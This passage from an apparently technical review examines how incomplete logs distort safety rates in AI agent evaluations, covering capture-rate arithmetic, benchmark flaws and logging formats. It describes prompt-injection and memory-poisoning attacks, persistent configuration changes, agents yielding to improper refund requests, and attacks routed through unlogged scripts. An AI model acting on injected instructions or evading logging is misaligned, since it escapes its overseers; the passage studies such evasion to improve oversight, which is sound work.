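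The logs also showed a difference in safety. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Because the two models had roughly equal pass^5 scores, an airline comparing only those scores would have missed this difference.

Reading logs takes judgment, and automated readers make mistakes. The judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, flagged 35 and 33 tasks, while the manual review found faults in 25. An earlier review by Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon, which Kirgis and colleagues found only after finishing their own, agreed with the manual review on 41 of the 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues also warn that reconstructing exactly what an agent saw can be hard, because the benchmark, the agent's harness and the model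 provider each supply part of the prompt. Reading the logs can't recover a part that nobody logged, such as an instruction that removed the model's earlier reasoning.

### Extra access in a cyber range

Repeated runs can give the same result even when they all start from the wrong state. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports tests on AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. AISI had planted a weak route in an earlier range, but not in this one. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), the purpose was to find out whether models could discover and exploit their own path through a network that security experts had reviewed. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

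GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But AISI disclosed that a wrong setting had given the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The models had no login credentials, but they began in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

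This was uncontrolled state, and resetting the range between runs would only have restored the same error. The success rate would not have revealed it either, since 12 successes out of 12 look the same whether the starting point is right or wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the extra access wasn't enough by itself to solve the range. The result remains strong evidence of what the two Astra models can do once inside a hardened network, but it is weaker evidence that they could have got in from outside. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test the two starting points separately, with one set of runs starting outside the network and another starting with a foothold inside it.

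## How does a missing record change a safety rate?

An evaluator who counts unsafe runs from a log will count a run as safe if the log omits the unsafe change. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of research on attacks against agents, lists incomplete capture of execution state among the reasons results are hard to compare and reproduce. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the error and shows when more runs would help.

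### The observed rate

Suppose an evaluation tests whether an agent saves an attacker's instruction to its memory. Let p be the true unsafe rate, the share of runs in which the agent does this. Let c be the capture rate for these changes, the share of them that appear in the record. Assume that the record contains no false alarms. The evaluator then counts a run as unsafe only if the agent made the change, which has probability p, and the record shows it, which has probability c. The expected observed rate is therefore

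cp

If c were the same for every model, the evaluator would understate every rate by the same factor and would still expect to rank the models correctly. With different capture rates, the ranking can reverse:

| | True unsafe rate (p) | Capture rate (c) | Expected observed rate (cp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | 6% |

Model B is unsafe twice as often but looks safer. This happens whenever the ratio between the capture rates (here 3) is larger than the ratio between the true rates (here 2).

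Capture rates can differ even if both models run in the same harness, because models may favor different write paths. Let w_k be the share of a model's unsafe changes that go through write path k, and let c_k be the harness's capture rate for that path. The model's overall capture rate is the weighted average

c = Σ w_k c_k

Suppose the harness records every change made with the memory tool but only 20% of the changes that shell commands make to memory files. If model A uses the memory tool for seven of every eight unsafe changes, the harness records 7/8 × 100% + 1/8 × 20% = 90% of its unsafe changes. If model B uses the tool for only one in eight, the harness records 30%. Model B may just edit files from the command line more often, without trying to hide anything.

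Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that evaluators should hold the harness fixed when they compare models. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the harness, for instance because one harness drops old messages that another would retrieve. That is a good reason to fix the harness, but models A and B already share one, so the evaluator would still need a separate capture rate for each.

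More runs don't help either, and can make the result more misleading. With an observed rate of 9% for model A in 100 runs, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 3.4% to 14.6%, which includes the true rate of 10%. After 10,000 runs at the same observed rate, the interval is about 8.4% to 9.6%, which excludes it. An evaluator who knows the capture rate c can correct the observed rate by dividing it by c, but any error in c carries over to the corrected rate. If the evaluator believed that model B's capture rate was 45% instead of 30%, the corrected rate would be 13% instead of 20%.

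### Zero unsafe runs

Missing records matter even when an evaluator finds no unsafe runs at all. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no unsafe change in n runs is (1 − cp)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − cp)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − cp) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When cp is small, ln(1 − cp) is close to −cp, so the upper bound is approximately

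p = 3/(cn)

With full capture, the bound becomes 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 clean runs, the bound is 1% at full capture and 1.67% at 60% capture. At that lower rate, the evaluator would need 500 clean runs to get back to 1%.

An evaluator who knows only that c is at least 50% can put 50% into the formula and get a valid bound of 2%. If c is unknown, it could be close to zero, so there is no useful bound. There is also no useful bound for a write path that the harness doesn't monitor, because its capture rate is zero. Even a million clean runs would provide no evidence about unsafe changes made through that path.

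### Runs with known gaps

When the evaluator knows which runs have incomplete records, perhaps because the logger crashed, they can bound the share of unsafe runs without using c. If u runs out of n were unsafe and m were undetermined, the true share lies between u/n, if every undetermined run was safe, and (u + m)/n, if every one was unsafe. With 12 unsafe and 20 undetermined runs out of 200, the share is between 6% and 16%.

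Dropping the 20 runs with gaps and reporting 12 out of 180, or 6.7%, assumes that those runs were like the others. That may be false, because a script that tampers with an agent's memory might also be more likely to crash the logger.

Statisticians and economists call this approach partial identification. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes it as estimating the set of all values that fit the available data and assumptions. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) gives missing outcomes as the first application, and starts from the point that statistical inference always needs assumptions about the population and how it was sampled, as well as data. The evaluator gets the range of 6% to 16% by assuming nothing about the missing outcomes.

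The width of this range equals the share of undetermined runs, so it stays at 10 points if the evaluator runs 2,000 tests and a tenth of them still have gaps. *Partial Identification*, an interactive teaching page, shows that the width of a related bound is the same with 100 observations as with 5,000. More runs do reduce sampling error, which is separate from this range. For a claim about future runs, adding a 95% margin for sampling error at each end widens the range in the example to about 3.5% to 22%.

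Existing benchmarks don't always report such a range. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) used 400 test cases from Agent Security Bench (ASB), which offers agents a malicious tool with an injected instruction in its description. One of ASB's defenses puts markers called delimiters around the user's task. When they tried this defense on the model Mistral-Nemo-12B, the software that formats the model's prompts rejected 71 of the 400 cases. The attack succeeded in 120 of the other 329, so its success rate over all 400 was between 30.0% and 47.8%.

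ASB has no verdict for a run that failed to measure anything, so it scored the 71 cases as failed attacks and reported 30.0%, the lowest value in the range. Without the defense, it reported 30.5%. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run of the comparison, the defense raised the attack success rate from 30.3% to 35.6%. Four other runs were launched by mistake with an incompatible client. The software rejected every request in those runs, and ASB reported a perfect score of 0%. Bounite and Iklassov, who ran these tests, recommend adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", and reporting its share next to every attack success rate. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents under attack in conversation, already reports how far its average failure rate would move if all excluded cases were safe or all were failures.

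### Runs that share state

The formula 3/(cn) assumes that the runs are independent, but they may not be if the agent keeps memory from earlier runs. Suppose an evaluator does 300 runs in 10 sessions of 30, and the agent keeps its memory throughout each session. In the extreme case, what the agent stores in a session's first run decides the outcome of the other 29, so the evaluator has only 10 independent results. If all the runs are clean and capture is complete, the 95% upper bound is then 26% rather than 1%.

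Usually the dependence is weaker. If each session has m runs and the outcomes of two runs in the same session have correlation ρ, the variance of the overall rate is larger than for independent runs by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 30 runs per session and a correlation of only 0.1, this factor is 3.9, so 300 runs give about as much precision as 77 independent ones.

Bounite and Iklassov measured this kind of dependence. ASB is written in Python, which uses a random number called the hash seed when it stores certain collections. A single seed affects the order of the tools in all 400 ASB cases. Across seven models, the variance in attack success rate between seeds averaged 1.7 times what independent cases would produce. When each case had its own random order, the ratio fell to 0.9.

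Similar tasks can create dependence too. *TACT-Bench* has 17 families of scenarios with nine variations each. Treating all the variations as independent gives a 95% interval for one assistant's failure rate that extends 7 to 8 points on each side, while resampling whole families gives about 18 points. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unneeded access defenses leave open to agents, resamples its 97 tasks rather than the individual tests, because one mistake in a task's policy can affect every test of that task. Repeating an identical request on a deterministic server doesn't produce a new observation, and *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) calls such repeats replays.

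For a stateful agent, the evaluator should therefore resample whole groups of runs that shared memory. This requires a record of which runs shared it. If parallel tests of Claude Code share a folder of notes and the log doesn't cover that folder, the evaluator will treat the tests as independent and report a confidence interval that is too narrow.

### Did the attack reach memory?

An attack through memory succeeds only if malicious content gets into the agent's memory and the agent then acts on it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) notes that some papers report an injection success rate for the first step separately from the attack success rate. If the agent never stored the content, the run doesn't show whether the agent would have resisted it. For this reason, *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of attacks on web agents, treats a low attack success rate as evidence of robustness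 only if most runs exposed the agent to the attack. It labels a run inconclusive if the agent never encountered the attack and gave no security warning.

Evaluators can deal with this by dividing the number of harmful runs by the number in which the attack reached memory, but the result then depends on a second count, which may also be wrong. Suppose the attack reaches memory in 100 of 200 runs and the agent later acts on it in 20, so the true conditional rate is 20%. If the harness records only 40 of the 100 memory writes but all 20 harmful actions, the evaluator will report 50%. If the memory tool sometimes reports success without storing anything, the log might show 160 writes, and the evaluator will report 12.5%. In both cases, the overall rate is still 20 out of 200, so checking it wouldn't reveal the mistake.

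The evaluator could instead count harmful actions in only the 40 runs with a recorded write. This gives the right answer if recorded writes lead to harm as often as unrecorded ones. The two rates may differ, for instance if the harness records notes the agent writes but not notes a hostile script inserts.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) generalizes the problem. A test scenario can run without error and still measure nothing, for example if the attack couldn't have succeeded whatever the agent did. The paper proposes checks for this, and one of its corrected results overturned an earlier claim about a "capability barrier" in agent security.

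### Was memory the cause?

Even an accurate unsafe rate doesn't show that the agent's memory caused the unsafe responses. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that answered emails from the archives of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Over 1,867 emails from one employee's mailbox, the count of unsafe responses kept rising, but it also rose for an agent without memory. The emails had become more sensitive as the collapse approached.

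To separate the two effects, Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept the test questions fixed and changed only the memory. They built up an agent's memory from a series of harmless office emails and took a snapshot after every 200. At each snapshot they asked the same 40 questions in read-only mode, so no answer could influence a later one. They also ran each question without any memory. They called a violation memory-induced only if the response with memory was unsafe, the matched response without memory was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved. The last condition matters because model outputs vary. If memory had no effect and each response had an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, 9% of pairs would still meet the first two conditions.

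They tested eight memory designs in a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registrar's office and the Enron mailboxes. Memory-induced violations generally became more common as memory grew. In the two simulated offices, designs that search widely through old memories reached rates of about 30–50%, while a design that favors recent messages often stayed at 10–20%. Shuffling the stored emails did not remove the upward trend, so the amount of content seems to matter more than its order. These rates don't estimate how often deployed agents fail, because some questions were chosen for having caused violations in a pilot run.

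The rates also depend on an automated judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, which raised many false alarms. If f is the share of safe runs that a judge wrongly flags, the expected observed rate becomes

cp + f(1 − p)

A human annotator checked 855 pairs of responses, with these results:

| | Unsafe according to the human | Unsafe according to the judge | Safe responses that the judge flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
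| Without memory | 83 (9.7%) | 114 (13.3%) | 35 of 772 (4.5%) |
| With memory | 177 (20.7%) | 287 (33.6%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) |

The judge missed only two unsafe responses in the group with memory, so c was almost 1 there. But f was nearly four times as high with memory as without it, so the judge's labels exaggerate how much less safe memory made the audited responses. The gap between the two groups is 20 points by the judge's labels and 11 points by the human's.

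Al-Tawaha and colleagues say their reported rates are upper bounds. They argue that the judge's errors can't explain the upward trend because none of the error types depends on how much memory has accumulated. That argument would be stronger if they reported a false-alarm rate for each snapshot, because that rate differed so much between responses with and without memory.

In a second experiment, Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted unique strings as fake credentials on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that keep their memory in ordinary text files. They did not need a judge, because they could search for the strings in the agent's replies, the files it wrote and the log of its tool calls. An agent can keep a credential out of its reply but still write it to a file, so searching only the replies would have lowered the capture rate. In all seven combinations of model and platform,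 exposures became more common as the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless developer notes. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, although with 20 test tasks this is only the difference between two failures and six.

Matched runs can isolate the effect of memory only if the run without memory has none. If the evaluator's list of write paths is incomplete, some memory could remain in both runs and make its effect look smaller than it is.

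### The order of the tools

Two runs can also differ because of state unrelated to the agent, the attack or the defense. Bounite and Iklassov call this content-free state. An example is the tool order in ASB, which is part of the prompt but would not appear in a log of tool calls.

One experiment ran seven open-weight models on ASB's 400 cases, using servers set up to give the same output every time. Repeated runs with the same hash seed gave identical results. With different seeds, up to 17% of a model's verdicts changed, but its attack success rate moved by at most 5 points because most of the changes canceled out. Tool order explained all of the changed verdicts. In the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds happened to produce the same tool order, the verdict never changed.

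Fixing the tool order made the results repeatable but introduced a bias. In ASB, the names of malicious tools start with a capital letter and those of harmless tools are lowercase. The sort places capitals first, so the malicious tool comes first in the list. For Llama-3.1-8B, sorting the list instead of reverse-sorting it raised the number of successful attacks from 118 to 193. The model looked 12.6 points more vulnerable than Mistral-Nemo-12B with the sorted list, but the two were 0.4 points apart with the reverse-sorted list.

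Bounite and Iklassov propose a strict test for whether a defense caused a change in the attack success rate. The evaluator runs the defended and undefended agents twice each, with different seeds, and finds the share of each agent's verdicts that changed between runs. The sum of the two shares is the margin. Each changed verdict moves a success rate by at most one case, so other seeds can't reverse an effect larger than the margin unless they change more verdicts. For example, ASB's "sandwich" defense, which repeats the user's task after every tool result, reduced Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another. Switching seeds changed 59 verdicts without the defense and 44 with it, so the margin is 103/400, or 25.8 points, which is larger than either reduction.

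Across 18 combinations of model and defense, only five effects passed the test. Among these, the delimiters defense lowered the attack success rate of Qwen3.5-9B and raised that of Qwen3-8B. With the delimiters, Qwen3.5-9B called a tool in 44% of cases instead of 81%, but when it did call one, the attack succeeded about as often as before, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the model became safer. The original ASB paper reported 39 effects of these defenses from single runs, and 32 of them were no larger than the 5 points that a change of seed alone could produce. That paper used different models, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

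The test is deliberately conservative and can reject real effects. Bounite and Iklassov averaged the sandwich defense's results over eight new random tool orders, using the same orders with and without the defense, and confirmed a 4.8-point reduction for Llama-3.1-8B (p = 0.016). The method has not separated the seed's influence for commercial models because their outputs vary too much. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, repeating an identical run changed 13.8% of the verdicts.

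### What more runs can and can't fix

Repeated runs are the right remedy for random variation, but many researchers don't use them. Bounite and Iklassov cite *Attack Success Rate Is Not a Number* (2026), by Pathade, Pawar and Patil, as finding that most papers on agent security report neither repeated runs nor variance, and that single runs can rank defenses in the wrong order. They also cite a study by Jia and colleagues in which up to 35% of single-run labels on AgentDojo, another security benchmark, changed on a rerun. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Li (2026) asked a company's document-search agent 739 questions ten times each. The agent found the correct page at least once for 69.4% of the questions but all ten times for only 50.9%, a gap that a single run per question could not have revealed.

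Repetition works here because the random factors can vary from run to run. A sorted tool list and a write path that the logger doesn't cover stay the same in every run, so the evaluator has to change the tool order or log the missing path to learn anything about their effects.

More runs also can't correct a test that counts the wrong thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticizes a study in which attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seemed to succeed most often, over 80% of the time, on prompts about political activities. It argues that these prompts were a poor test because answering them wouldn't necessarily break the developer's rules.

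The largest reduction in Bounite and Iklassov's study has a similar weakness. A defense that wraps a warning around the user's task lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's attack success rate by about 26 percentage points, and the effect easily passed their test. But in 76 of the 110 cases where the defense stopped an attack, the agent made no tool calls. It wrote out a plan instead of doing the work, and ASB counted this as resisting the attack. Bounite and Iklassov therefore recommend reporting how often the agent acts, along with the attack success rate among the runs in which it does. The success rate among those runs also fell, from 32.8% to 11.9%, so the defense did more than make the agent inactive.

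## What do current harnesses and tracing formats record, and what do they omit?

To correct an unsafe rate for missing records, an evaluator has to know which changes the logging software can record. Many tools log only the calls a model makes. Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations, also logs changes to the state it manages, and its documentation lists the kinds of events a log can contain.

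### Inspect's log of its own state

When Inspect starts a test case, it logs the case and its initial state, then logs later changes to that state rather than full copies. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, as of May 2026, describes two event types for these changes, both of which use JSON. A StateEvent lists changes to the TaskState, the object that holds the run's current state. A StoreEvent lists changes to the Store, a set of named values that tools and other parts of the test can share. If a tool changes one value out of fifty, the StoreEvent lists only that change.

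UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util* includes a function that rebuilds the Store by replaying the changes in order. The function skips events from nested steps because the outermost step's event already includes their changes. Some of Inspect's built-in tools, including its memory tool, keep their data in the Store, so Inspect logs what they save automatically.

The log records less about where a value came from. The only fields specific to a StoreEvent are its type and its list of changes. A reader can look in the surrounding step for what wrote the value, but no field links the new value to the message or web page it came from. The log can therefore support PROV's *wasGeneratedBy* relation but not *wasDerivedFrom*.

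Values also have to be convertible to JSON before Inspect can log them. UK AISI explains how to make custom objects convertible, but its description of the Store doesn't cover what the log shows for a value that can't be converted. An evaluator who stores such a value, perhaps an open database connection, should check a trial log before relying on the logs.

### Files, databases and other agents' memory

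Inspect logs an agent's work in its sandbox under a separate event type, the SandboxEvent, which records three actions: running a command, reading a file and writing a file. Inspect cuts the logged input and output to 100 lines. The event for a tool call has a field for the number of bytes removed from the result, but UK AISI lists no such field for a SandboxEvent.

Suppose the assistant in the earlier example ran in Inspect and kept preferences.md in the sandbox. Monday's write could produce an event with the file's name and new text. Tuesday's event would contain the command that ran the script, but not the names of the files the script changed.

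| Change | What the listed events record | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A value in the Store | The change | The source of the new value |
| A file written through Inspect's sandbox functions | The file's name and up to 100 lines of text | Any further text, and the source |
| A file changed by a script | The command, its result and up to 100 lines of output | Which files changed, and how |
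| An external database changed through a tool | The tool's arguments and result | The database's contents before and after |
| Memory that a third-party agent manages itself | Any part that appears in a logged prompt, command or result | The write itself |

The last three rows follow from the list of event types, none of which records file differences, database changes or writes to another agent's memory. An evaluator can still record these using Inspect's event for custom data. For example, a test could compare the agent's folder before and after each command and log the differences in that event. But the evaluator has to write that code and decide which folders it covers.

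Inspect records the prompt more fully. For each model call, it logs the input messages, available tools, settings and output, which covers much of what context assembly produces. It can also log the raw request sent to the provider. By default, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*, it keeps raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. This saves storage and is enough to check that the right kind of data is going out. But the default wouldn't help with a fault like Claude Code's reasoning bug, which began only after an idle hour, because the first few requests would look normal. One setting makes Inspect keep every raw call.

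For several major providers, Inspect also logs the provider's ID for each request, including retries, except when it sends requests in batches. The ID doesn't reveal whether something changed on the provider's side, but an evaluator who suspects a change can use it to ask the provider about a specific request.

If evaluators correct a score after a run using Inspect's score-editing function, the log keeps the original score and can record who changed it and why. But UK AISI shows how a program can load a log, alter it and write it back. The score history therefore can't establish that nobody changed the file in some other way.

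### OpenTelemetry and an experiment with planted faults

Companies that run agents often use general tracing tools instead of an evaluation framework. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such tools, represents each operation as a span with a start and an end. Its conventions for generative AI define common fields for operations such as model and tool calls.

Shah and Kathrotia compared these spans with the records they think a harness should write at each of its eight transfers. The spans supply timestamps, the roles of components and the IDs of tool calls. They don't label content by how trustworthy or sensitive it is, or record which user constraints a compaction dropped or which old memories went into a consolidated one. They also omit the number of times the agent has used an approval and any link between a rollback and the server's cache. The conventions don't ask for this information,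 but a developer could add it, since a harness can send Shah and Kathrotia's records as spans too.

To measure how much the missing fields matter, Shah and Kathrotia built a test harness and produced 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, though they included approved privileged actions, compactions and clean rollbacks. The other 120 contained planted faults, 20 from each of six families:

- a tool result with injected instructions and a forged statement of its source
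- a compaction that dropped a user's constraint
- a consolidation that made a memory seem more authoritative than its source
- an approval that the agent used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left old data in the server's cache
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or mishandled untrusted data

They then tried to find the faults from four kinds of record. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

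| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 28 of 120 (23.3%) | 42 of 120 (35.0%) | 13 of 120 (10.8%) |
| Log of tool calls | 20 of 120 (16.7%) | 0 | 20 of 120 (16.7%) |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 0 | 110 of 120 (91.7%) |
| Transfer records, with checks by a model | 118 of 120 (98.3%) | 0 | 118 of 120 (98.3%) |

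The spans produced so many false alarms because they contained no lasting record of approvals, which the checker needed to tell approved privileged actions from unapproved ones. Fixed checks on the transfer records missed only ten compactions, all of which had paraphrased a constraint away without dropping any identifier, such as a file name. A model that compared the meaning of the text before and after compaction found eight of them.

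A record like the spans could make the more dangerous of two agents look safer, because a checker using it flags harmless runs more often than unsafe ones. With the spans' detection rate (c = 23.3%) and false-alarm rate (f = 35%), the earlier formula cp + f(1 − p) gives an observed unsafe rate of 33.8% for an agent that is unsafe in 10% of runs and 29.2% for one that is unsafe in 50%.

These results favor the transfer records partly because Shah and Kathrotia created that format, chose the faults and wrote the checks. Several faults correspond directly to fields they had added. For example, a reused approval is easy to detect when the record counts how often the agent has used it. The experiment therefore shows that these fields are enough to detect these faults. It doesn't estimate how many faults the format would reveal in a real agent's logs, and Shah and Kathrotia say that tests with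 live models in production systems are still needed. They also acknowledge that an attacker could steer an agent onto a route without logging. Tuesday's script might be such a route.

Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which Kekatos and colleagues replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks sequences of actions against rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. General rules caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

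Removing fields from the transfer records gives a rough idea of how much each helps trace faults. The share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between pieces of content, to 65.0% without the approval and cache information, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of rewritten text. A different mix of faults could change which fields matter most.

A tamper-evident log can still have these gaps. Shah and Kathrotia describe two recent systems, the Agent Flight Recorder and AEGIS, in which each record includes a hash of the previous one, so later tampering can be detected. Both focus on tool calls, and as described, neither records compaction, consolidation or the state of the inference server.

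### HarnessAudit's hidden checks

Before a run, HarnessAudit (Liu, Guo and colleagues, May 2026) derives hidden rules from the task description. The rules cover which tools each agent may use, which records it may open and what it may tell other agents. The agents see only their goals, roles and tools. HarnessAudit does all scoring after the run and doesn't rely on an agent's account of its own work.

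HarnessAudit draws its evidence from the environment and from a trace of tool calls and messages between agents. In seven of the benchmark's eight domains, the tools act on a database that starts with fixed contents, and HarnessAudit saves the database at the end. For software engineering tasks, it saves the folder of code. It can then check a claimed result directly by querying the database or running tests on the code.

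This evidence doesn't depend on the agents' self-reports, but it does depend partly on the harness, because Liu and colleagues build the trace from the session files that Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw write. If a harness leaves a call out of its session file, the trace omits it too. The saved database might still show a change made by that call, but it wouldn't show that an agent had read a record without permission. The trace also has only five event types: trace start, trace end, tool calls, messages and access decisions. It has no separate event for compaction or for changes to the harness's memory or settings.

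Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness on 210 tasks. They scored safety in three areas: ordinary tools, tools that open protected records, and information flow. Each area's score for a task is

1 − min(1, 0.15L + 0.30H)

where L and H are the numbers of low- and high-severity violations. The average of the three scores then multiplies a second score, which is based mostly on task completion.

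Agents that completed more of the work were often less safe. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest completion score, 0.82, but averaged 0.43 for safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw scored 0.56 for completion and 0.77 for safety, and had the best overall result in the main table, 0.41 out of 1, although the paper's text gives the best result as 0.32. Tools that open protected records were the weakest area in all ten combinations of model and harness. Teams of agents also did worse than single agents, scoring 0.64 for ordinary tools compared with 0.91.

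The formula makes the safety score sensitive to missing records. Three high-severity violations in one area give a score of 0.10. If the session file omits two of them, the score rises to 0.70. A harness with poor logs could therefore look safer than one that records everything.

The score also depends on how much an agent does, because each repeat of a violation counts in full. GPT-5.4 scored lower for safety in Codex than in OpenClaw, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of actions it took in Codex. Some of those violations may have been minor, since calling a tool the task doesn't need counts as a low-severity violation.

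### Attacks that stay in storage

An attack can leave lasting changes even if it doesn't achieve its goal during the test. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests for both outcomes in 128 cases, each combining an ordinary task with a malicious instruction in a file, message or other item that the agent handles. A judge model, GPT-5.4, reads the transcript along with differences in the agent's folder, the contents of its persistent storage and the state of simulated outside services. It decides whether the attack succeeded and, separately, whether it changed the agent's memory, extensions, settings, policies or startup files.

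The two measures can rank harnesses differently, as these results for the model GLM-5.2 show:

| Harness | Attack success rate | Persistence rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 54.7% | 18.0% |
| Nanobot | 12.6% | 18.8% |
| Hermes | 23.8% | 4.0% |

Nanobot has the lowest attack success rate but the highest persistence rate. Its persistence rate is also higher than its attack success rate, so at least 6.2% of its runs must have stored something from an attack that failed. An evaluator who looked only at attack success would count those runs as safe, even though a later session could start from the altered state. Each HarnessRisk run is a single session, and the next starts from fresh state, so the benchmark measures what an attack left behind but not the harm it would cause later.

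The persistence rates are also less certain than they look. In a sample of 300 runs, the judge agreed with human reviewers about persistence 84.3% of the time. The 15.7% disagreement rate is similar in size to many of the persistence rates, which range from 4.0% to 23.9% across all the models and harnesses. Bai and colleagues warn that harnesses expose different amounts of their internal state, so a difference between their rates can reflect what the judge could see. This might partly explain Hermes's 4.0%.

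In HarnessRisk, attacks on configuration succeeded more often than any other kind in all three harnesses, typically by altering one value in a change the user had requested. In one case, the user asks the agent to set up a search index, and the accompanying file specifies a password-like token in plain text and sharing across the whole workspace. As with the spending limit in preferences.md, an entry recording only that the settings changed wouldn't show whether the agent had accepted those values.

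Other attacks worked by changing how the agent regarded a source. The agent first recognized a file as untrusted, but a later user message described it as approved or well maintained. Some agents then saved the file's contents to memory without checking. To reconstruct such an attack, an evaluator needs the file's original source, the later user message, and the text the agent saved.

*HarnessSafe* (2026) follows an attack through these stages. Its 328 cases cover seven kinds of storage in seven harnesses, and it records where each harness stopped the attack. Two harnesses could have the same final success rate even though one never stores the malicious text and the other stores it but blocks the resulting action, leaving text that still has to be removed.

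### Transcripts compared with the environment

An evaluator can estimate how much a transcript leaves out by also judging the same runs from the environment. *REDAgentBench* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 1,661 cases, with six models and three harnesses working in simulated email, banking and other services. According to Daniel Vaughan's summary of the paper, judging from transcripts understated the rate of harm by 7.73 to 11.72 percentage points.

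The average attack success rate in the study was 65.69%. If the true rate in these comparisons was similar, the number of harmful runs identified from transcripts was about 82% to 88% of the number identified from the environment. The transcripts could have missed more than the remaining 12% to 18%, because any false alarms would have offset some of the misses.

An agent's statements can also mislead a reader. In 17.92% of the confirmed harmful actions, the agent had stated the applicable rule before breaking it. A judge who treats such a statement as a sign of compliance would misjudge those runs even with a complete transcript.

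Many benchmarks check the environment with fixed tests, which cover only the places where their writers expected problems. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) instead gives a model judge read-only tools to inspect the environment. The study compared three versions of the judge, all with the same model, list of harms and reasoning budget. One read the transcript and the agent's final message, another inspected the environment without seeing the transcript, and the third could do both.

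The judge that saw both the transcript and the environment gathered less evidence and missed more harms than the judge that saw only the environment. Reframing the task also reversed some of the transcript judge's verdicts but did not change those based on the environment. An evaluator would therefore do better to run two separate judges and compare their verdicts than to give one judge all the evidence. The transcript judge is still necessary because an agent can read a confidential file and repeat its contents to the wrong person without changing the file.

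## How do operating systems try to log every change?

Most of the logs described so far would show that the assistant ran Tuesday's script, but not that the script changed preferences.md. The kernel, the core of an operating system, is better placed to record the change because ordinary programs can reach the disk or the network only through it, using system calls such as *open*, *write* and *rename*. A recorder in the kernel can therefore detect a change to a file whether it comes from a memory tool, a script or a person with a text editor.

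### The reference monitor

The idea of a checkpoint that no program can bypass comes from access control. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data or a device. The system must always invoke it, no program can be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test thoroughly. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned the first requirement into a general design principle, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance.

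Hi-Fi, a recorder that Pohly and colleagues built for Linux in 2012, applied this idea to provenance. It aimed to record whole-system provenance, which covers every event from the moment the machine starts until it shuts down. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) explains why a security tool needs this record to be complete and accurate. A single missing event can break the recorded link between an attack and its effects, while a false one can implicate a harmless program.

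A "provenance monitor" is a recorder that meets the three requirements. Earlier provenance monitors refused a program's request if they couldn't record it, for instance because the machine had run out of memory. In principle, this meant that nothing could happen without a record.

### The position of the hooks

The Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework is a set of hooks, points in the Linux kernel's code where the kernel calls a security module before carrying out a sensitive operation. The provenance recorders Hi-Fi, Linux Provenance Modules (Hi-Fi's successor) and CamFlow all create their records at these hooks. Their records can therefore be complete only if every relevant path through the kernel's code passes through a hook.

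Researchers had already verified the placement of the hooks for access control, which involves checking whether a program may open a file. Provenance recording is more demanding because it also requires detecting when information moves. Using static analysis, which studies source code without running it, Georget and colleagues found that the existing hooks, plus a small number of new ones, could intercept all flows of information between kernel objects such as processes, files and network connections. Pasquier and colleagues maintain a modified version of the framework based on this work. Both CamFlow and CamQuery, their system for analyzing CamFlow's records while the machine runs, use this version.

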